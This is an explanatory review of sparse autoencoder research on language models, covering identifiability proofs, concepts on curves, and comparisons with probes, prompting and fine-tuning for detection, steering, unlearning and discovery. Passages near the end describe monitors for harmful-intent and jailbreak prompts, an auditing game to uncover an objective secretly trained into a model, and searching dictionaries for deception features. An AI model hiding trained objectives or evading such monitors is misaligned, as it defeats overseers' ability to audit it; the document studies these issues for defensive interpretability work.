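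Even when the correct answer is unique, training may not find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, the true features were random directions in 100 dimensions, which almost certainly had a spark of 101. Each vector therefore had only one description using 20 of these directions, yet most SAE designs missed nearly all of the directions.

### Same directions, different activations

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without referring to true features. An SAE is nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give almost the same directions and almost the same activations, apart from order and sign. Matching directions do not guarantee matching activations. For example, a dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two at strength 1, but also the sum of the last two at strength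 about 0.75. Two runs could therefore learn this same dictionary but activate different features for the same input. The dictionary in Nelson and colleagues' proof is similarly contrived, so the proof shows that this can happen, not that it is common.

They also measured agreement in practice, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 features and k = 40 on Pythia-160M. Matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40 percent of the features active on an input in either run were active in both. With 40 active features per run, that is about 23 in common. Some of the disagreement must come from features whose directions did not match well.

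Stable activations don't guarantee stable directions either. Peng and colleagues point out that if a "dog" feature is active only when a "pet" feature is, then for any positive λ

z₁·pet + z₂·dog = (z₁ + λz₂)·pet + z₂·(dog − λ·pet)

Both sides use the same number of features, active on the same inputs, but the second direction differs. If "pet" and "dog" are perpendicular and λ is 1, the cosine between the two dog directions is only 0.71. So in a hierarchy, sparsity alone can determine when a feature is active without determining the direction a researcher would use for steering.

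To make both parts more stable, Nelson and colleagues relaxed the restricted isometry property. Checking the original property for every set of 40 features out of 4,096 would involve more than 10⁹⁶ sets. Their version applies only to sets formed by combining the features active on two random inputs from the data. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy it have nearly the same directions and activations if both reconstruct almost every input accurately and the features occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and strengthened it.

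Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, makes two changes to the TopK design. Activations can be negative, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. Training also penalises overlap among the 80 features that respond most strongly to an input. The penalty is the sum of each feature's squared cosines with the other 79, averaged over the 80 features. It would be about 0.10 for random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions. It was 0.18 for the TopK SAE and 0.11 for iSAE, so the features that respond most strongly to an input are almost as distinct in iSAE as random directions. A third version, iSAE-ME, also computes the activations in five steps instead of one.

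| Design, on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between runs | Shared active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 40% |
| TopK with negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 63% |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 53% |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 38% |

No version improved both stability and reconstruction on this model. iSAE was more stable than TopK but reconstructed less accurately, while iSAE-ME was less stable but more accurate. The whole gain in stability came from allowing negative activations, and adding the penalty reduced that gain. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty helped, raising the share of common active features from 52 to 59 percent. Negative activations also make features harder to interpret, since a feature can have one meaning when positive and another when negative, like the Llama neuron for English subjects and Spanish and Portuguese verbs.

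The results on synthetic data were far better. With randomly drawn directions, iSAE-ME runs shared 99.7 percent of their active features, compared with 11 percent for TopK runs. But the true feature strengths in these data were negative half the time, so a TopK SAE would have needed a dictionary twice as large.

The theorem gives no firm guarantee for the Pythia SAEs, because it requires a small error on almost every input, and their error averaged 15 to 18 percent of the input's squared length. Nelson and colleagues also say that meeting their condition does not show that an SAE has recovered the true features, or that its stability will carry over to other data.

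### Proofs that training recovers the true features

Other theorems concern whether an SAE would recover known features from activations built out of them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived the best solution for an SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode. This SAE can get the strengths of features wrong even when it has their directions exactly right. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. Those two mostly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the strongest feature appears weaker than the first. No method could recover the true strengths from this activation vector alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector.

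In the second example, the encoder partly causes the error. A vector is the sum of three directions at 120 degrees to each other, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0, although 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reconstruct the vector exactly.

Cui and colleagues prove that the correct solution is optimal and unique when features are so rare that almost no input contains two. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. A space of m dimensions holds at most 2m such directions, which would limit Gemma-2-2B to 4,608 features per layer. The theorem therefore covers only mild superposition, and language model activations probably violate its rarity condition too.

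*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features per input and many more features than dimensions. Its method adjusts each SAE feature's bias until the feature is active at a target frequency. For a simplified version of the method, the paper proves that every true feature ends up closely aligned with at least one SAE feature. The proof assumes random feature directions, a small fixed number of features per input, and features that occur about equally often.

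It also limits how often features occur together. With n features, the fraction of one feature's occurrences that also contain any given other feature must be well below 1/√n. For 65,536 features, that is 0.4 percent. Real concepts exceed this limit whenever one implies another. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or about 6 percent.

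The theorem also requires too many SAE features. For three equally strong features per input and a target frequency of 1 percent, it requires roughly a million SAE features per true feature, while the simulations needed no more than about three. Chen and colleagues explain that the proof assumes SAE features learn independently, whereas in practice, once one has learned a direction, others are less likely to learn it. Their definition of identifiability also allows feature splitting. Another dictionary may split each true feature into several pieces, as long as the pieces add up to it, so only the smallest valid dictionary is unique.

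A model must also store concepts linearly before an SAE can recover them as directions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that if a classifier's representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of the best representation that affects the answer is a linear function of the underlying variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. A language model chooses among far more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the layer could have too few dimensions, but this depends on how many dimensions of the underlying variables affect the next token.

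In the first situation, if the variables are sparse and the spark condition holds, each representation corresponds to only one sparse set of variables. In the simulations, a decoder given the correct directions recovered the variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which had to find the directions itself, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and did notably worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap in their theory is that real data may not come from a sparse process, and they suspect that no amount of evidence could settle whether it does.

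### Concepts that lie on curves

These proofs assume that each feature has a fixed direction and varies only in strength. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts instead lie on curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in only one thing, such as the day, year, temperature or colour, and examined the activation vectors at layer 19. The days of the week formed a ring, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they gradually moved the activations from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the geometry seems to matter for the model's behaviour.

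A concept represented as a ring may have no unique dictionary. Four features, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on the ring with at most two active, and they do this equally well if all four are rotated by the same angle. Alternatively, ten features can be spaced evenly around the ring, with only the nearest one active. This leaves an average squared error of about 3 percent of the squared radius, and twenty features leave under 1 percent. Adding more features always reduces this error further, so no particular number is the right one.

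Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" to mean that a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape. In tiling, different features cover different regions. Tiling is called shattering if the features are almost never active together, and dilution if many overlap but no small group spans the shape. In synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, capture was best at about 4 active features per input. SAEs with fewer active features tended to shatter the shapes, and SAEs with more tended to dilute them.

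They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, with 64 to 256 active features, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Reconstructing a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these features would not learn that it belonged to a curve.

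Decoder directions do not reliably show which features belong together, because features covering different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. With it, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups harder to identify.

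They suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may disagree because each divides the same shapes in a different but "equally valid" way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features share a region across runs, which is consistent with this, but the region is too large to be clear evidence for simple curves.

Bhalla and colleagues say that "manifold" is partly a convention and partly a hope, and that their model of added shapes is an abstraction for analysis, not a claim about how networks must work. They don't think curvature is a reason to reject SAEs, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads a shape over many features. Their evidence comes mainly from one layer of one model and from concepts chosen because they vary continuously, so it doesn't show what share of all concepts lie on curves.

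### Can separate features produce a curve?

Peng and colleagues, who defend atomic features, reply that correlated activations are enough to produce such shapes, even if the features' directions are unrelated. Suppose each day of the week has its own feature, with a direction perpendicular to the other six, and a mention of a day activates that day's feature at strength 1 and those of the days before and after it at 0.5. The resulting activation vectors have a dot product of 1 for neighbouring days, 0.25 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Principal component analysis of the seven vectors gives a ring in a plane that holds 81 percent of their variance. A picture of a ring therefore cannot show whether the model stores days as positions in a plane or as seven separate features.

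Peng and colleagues also found small sets of SAE features that reproduce the shapes for dates and colours in embedding models. The colour features worked across hex codes, ordinary text and images, which is some evidence that they aren't just arbitrary pieces of a surface. The Llama features for last digits and decades also fit this view, because a year could be a combination of the two. Smooth steering fits both accounts, since moving from Wednesday to Thursday would gradually change the strengths of the separate features.

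The days of the week may be a poor test. There are only seven, so an SAE could reliably learn one feature per day even if the model places them on a ring. Colour and temperature are more informative because they vary continuously. If the model has separate colour features, SAEs trained with different seeds should divide the colours at the same hues. If it represents colours on a smooth surface, the divisions should shift from run to run, unless some hues are so much more common in the training text that every SAE learns those.

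## For which uses are the features reliable enough?

Many uses of extracted features don't depend on whether there is a single correct dictionary. For example, a monitor needs a feature that responds whenever a concept is present, but it doesn't matter if another training run would have produced a different feature. The table lists common uses and what each requires.

| Use | What the features need | What the use can do without |
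|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | High precision and recall, including on unfamiliar text | Causal effect, uniqueness |
| Steering a model | An effect that matches the label, with few side effects | Recall, completeness |
| Removing a concept | Effects that cover the whole concept and little else | Uniqueness |
| Suggesting hypotheses about data | Clear meanings and reasonable precision | Recall, causal effect, uniqueness |
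| Explaining a particular answer | Clear meanings, causal effect and a small reconstruction error on that prompt | Uniqueness |
| Showing that a model lacks some kind of concept | Completeness and recall | Uniqueness |

In the first three uses, the user can name the concept in advance, so features have to compete with methods built for that concept.

### Detecting a known concept

For detection, the main alternative to SAE features is a linear probe trained on the activation vector itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It used the activation vector at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines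 were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression on the full vector.

When many methods are compared on many tasks, some SAE probe will score best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task by its score on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. An SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

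SAE probes also gave no average benefit with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half the training labels flipped. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was inactive on the French phrase.

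Using only the last token might put SAEs at a disadvantage, so Kantamneni and colleagues also took each feature's maximum over the whole text. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. A baseline that learned which tokens to attend to cut that share to 8.7 percent. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the team found a strong baseline.

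Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a safety task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals), and others looked harmful but only asked for something innocuous, such as counting the words in a harmful request. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocuous tasks.

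A linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on this test. Single SAE features could not even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it and worked well on prompts similar to the training data, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the relevant information was missing from the dictionary altogether. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its AUC fell by 0.048 on new prompts but by only 0.002 on familiar ones, so an evaluation on familiar prompts would have mostly missed the loss.

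Sam Marks, who worked on sparse feature circuits, objected that such experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalise better, because harmful intent may depend on many of the model's concepts. Someone replied in the same discussion that a large gap still counts against SAEs, since people want to detect harmful intent and the dictionary has no good feature for it. Both points seem right. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the model itself uses the features, but someone building a monitor for a concept with labelled examples should start with a linear probe.

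In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report better results for features. They built classifiers that recognise AI-written text, and kept only features whose descriptions predicted activation strength with a correlation of at least 0.7. On text like the training data, a classifier that used features of the original Gemma 2 2B had an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.998 for a version of the model fine-tuned for the task. On one test set from other sources, the feature-based classifier scored higher, with 0.953 compared with 0.856 for the fine-tuned model.

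The improvement may come from the original model's activations rather than from the SAE. When Dugan and colleagues took features from the fine-tuned model instead, the AUC rose to 0.992 on text like the training data but fell to 0.824 on the other test set. If the original model's activations generalise better, a linear probe on them could do as well as the SAE features, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The SAE features do provide a readable list of reasons for each decision, which matters to a student accused of submitting AI-written work.

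### Steering

Steering competes with simply telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both on 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (r) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

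3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0. The table shows average scores, together with AUCs from a separate test of how well each method detects the same concepts.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
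| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples removes most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection but doesn't help with steering. The contrast is even clearer for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score but the worst steering score in the table. The detection test was fairly easy, though, since counting words did about as well as the best SAE feature.

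Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor steering to the labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore selected features by their effects. They amplified each feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and checked whether the tokens favoured by its decoder direction became likely. If the highest-ranked of these tokens has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the feature's output score is approximately

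(1 − r/V)p

A feature that responds to the word "primary" had an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for hair scored 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

When Arad and colleagues kept only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1, their steering scores on AxBench were 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting 1.075 and 1.072. The original SAE scores were much lower, at 0.191 and 0.140, but the filter accounts for only part of the improvement, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also makes the test easier, because each AxBench concept comes from one SAE feature, and dropping the feature drops the concept. LoRA was scored on all 500 concepts.

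Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and matched features to tags by how well a feature's activity predicted the tag. After some filtering, including by output score, they kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score on several sites but stayed below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features that matched a human label well usually had the expected effect.

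Automated interpretability scores are a poorer guide to how well SAEs work for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 SAEs and reports a rank correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering scores. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs is better at steering about 65 percent of the time. Selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by 53 percent over selecting them by output score. Among the features selected this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

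All these gains come from choosing which features to use, and the last two studies also choose which concepts to test. The results show that a dictionary contains many features that steer well, but it may have none for the particular concept someone needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in products than in research, where a successful edit is evidence that a label is right.

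### Removing a concept

A method for removing a concept must be scored on how well it preserves other concepts as well as on how well it removes the target. *ESSI* (2026) describes such a test for image generators, with 50 prompts for each of 20 objects. After the edit, one score is the share of the 50 target images in which a classifier no longer recognises the object, and the other is the share of the remaining 950 images in which it still recognises the right object. As on RAVEL, the two scores average about 0.5 if the edit does nothing or if it ruins every image, so only an average well above 0.5 indicates selective removal.

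Some of the better results come from image generators. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains an SAE with labels so that each object gets its own feature, and reports an average score 9.22 points above SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an unsupervised SAE. Having one feature per object also means a user only has to try 7 strengths to find the right setting, compared with up to 210 combinations for an unsupervised SAE (up to 30 different numbers of features at 7 strengths each). However, someone has to list and label the objects before training. Concepts also still interfere with each other, and cats are a problem case.

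Knowledge in language models is harder to remove. In experiments by Farrell and colleagues (2024), cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, holding related SAE features at fixed values removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than other methods did. *CRISP* (2025) compares removal through SAE features with two methods that change whole activation vectors, RMU and ELM. Its measures include accuracy on the unwanted subject, accuracy on related material the model should retain, general knowledge and fluency. The overall score is again a harmonic mean, so a method that ruins fluency cannot make up for it by forgetting more.

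A concept can survive the removal of its feature. Absorption may have put part of the concept into more specific features, and part may lie in the reconstruction error, as DeepMind's probing results suggest for harmful intent. Edits that preserve the error leave that second part in place, but discarding the error damages unrelated abilities.

Features have an advantage when nobody has labelled examples of the unwanted concept. Marks and colleagues used features to correct a classifier that predicted a person's profession from a biography but relied partly on gender. People read the feature descriptions and removed the features related to gender, without any data labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it seemed, but still thinks the method could help where no such shortcut exists.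 Karvonen and colleagues also found that features worked better than the alternatives for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these disappointing results come from tasks in which the user supplies the concept, namely detection, steering and removal. SAEs should be more useful when the task is to find the concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" A linear probe can't answer that with a list of separate concepts, but an SAE's dictionary provides thousands of candidates.

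Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, had a language model describe each one, and used the descriptions as hypotheses. Expressions of surprise in headlines predicted more engagement, and mentions of food safety problems in restaurant reviews predicted lower ratings. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

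Unreliable features can still be useful for discovery because the researcher can stop using a feature once it has suggested a concept. A language model or a person can label every headline for surprise directly, and the researcher can then test the hypothesis using only those labels. A different seed might lead to different hypotheses, but each could be checked the same way.

Even before that check, low recall does little harm here, and false alarms matter more than misses. Suppose 10 percent of headlines express surprise and get 120 clicks on average, while the others get 100. A feature that is active on half of the surprising headlines, and on nothing else, shows a difference of 19 clicks instead of 20, because the headlines where it is inactive average about 101. If the feature is also active on an equal number of unsurprising headlines, the difference shrinks to about 9.

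Testing many candidate features also risks false positives. If 10,000 features have nothing to do with clicks, about 500 will still pass a significance test at the usual 5 percent level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore tests the many hypotheses it generates with methods designed for multiple testing. A feature may also predict the outcome only because it tracks something the researcher already knows about, such as a headline's topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for such factors when selecting features.

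The same approach can reveal problems in a dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the probes, so the correction also helped the linear probe, which later outperformed the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They could have found this without an SAE, since a linear probe trained on the dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text.

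### Investigating a model's behaviour

Researchers at AI companies also use features to form hypotheses about their own models. In a 2025 investigation described by Peng, Movva and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoder features to study how a model writes rhymes. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line. When the model added 36 and 59, some features represented the rough size of the two numbers and others represented the final digit of the sum, 5. Together they led to the answer, 95.

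Lindsey and colleagues used interventions to confirm that the model planned its rhyme, which matters more here than a high interpretability score. The "rabbit" feature also had to be precise, because if it had responded to every animal, its activity after a line about a carrot would have been weak evidence for a planned rhyme. These findings explain particular answers and don't show how often a model plans ahead.

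Features can also describe how models differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used them to compare chatbots' answers and found that Grok 4 asked users for more context and offered further help more often than GPT-5 did. Other studies cited by Peng, Movva and colleagues found that one version of an open model handled archaic spellings better than another, and that human raters in a preference dataset often favoured toxic answers. People can check all these claims by reading the answers, without relying on the SAE.

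Simpler methods sometimes find the same things as SAEs. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to discover an objective that others had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs, which had seemed useful for this task. Marks concludes that training data are easier to understand without interpretability methods than he had thought.

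Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Their own probing results would not have been enough for this decision, but other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removal, and the successes were few and mostly in narrow settings. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring datasets and puzzling behaviour, and DeepMind researchers have continued to use them that way. McDougall, a co-author of the 2025 report, worked on the 2026 detector for AI-written text, which uses DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries.

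Marks was less disappointed because he had expected less. He treats SAEs as a kind of clustering method that is loosely linked to a model's mechanisms, and thinks that if interpretability is ever useful, it will have to be useful in a vague, approximate form. Many others had hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents and check the list for dangerous concepts. That plan requires a complete dictionary, and no current SAE comes close to providing one. If an auditor searches a dictionary for features related to deception and finds none, the concept may still be in the reconstruction error, in features with other labels, or in a feature that only another training run would have found.
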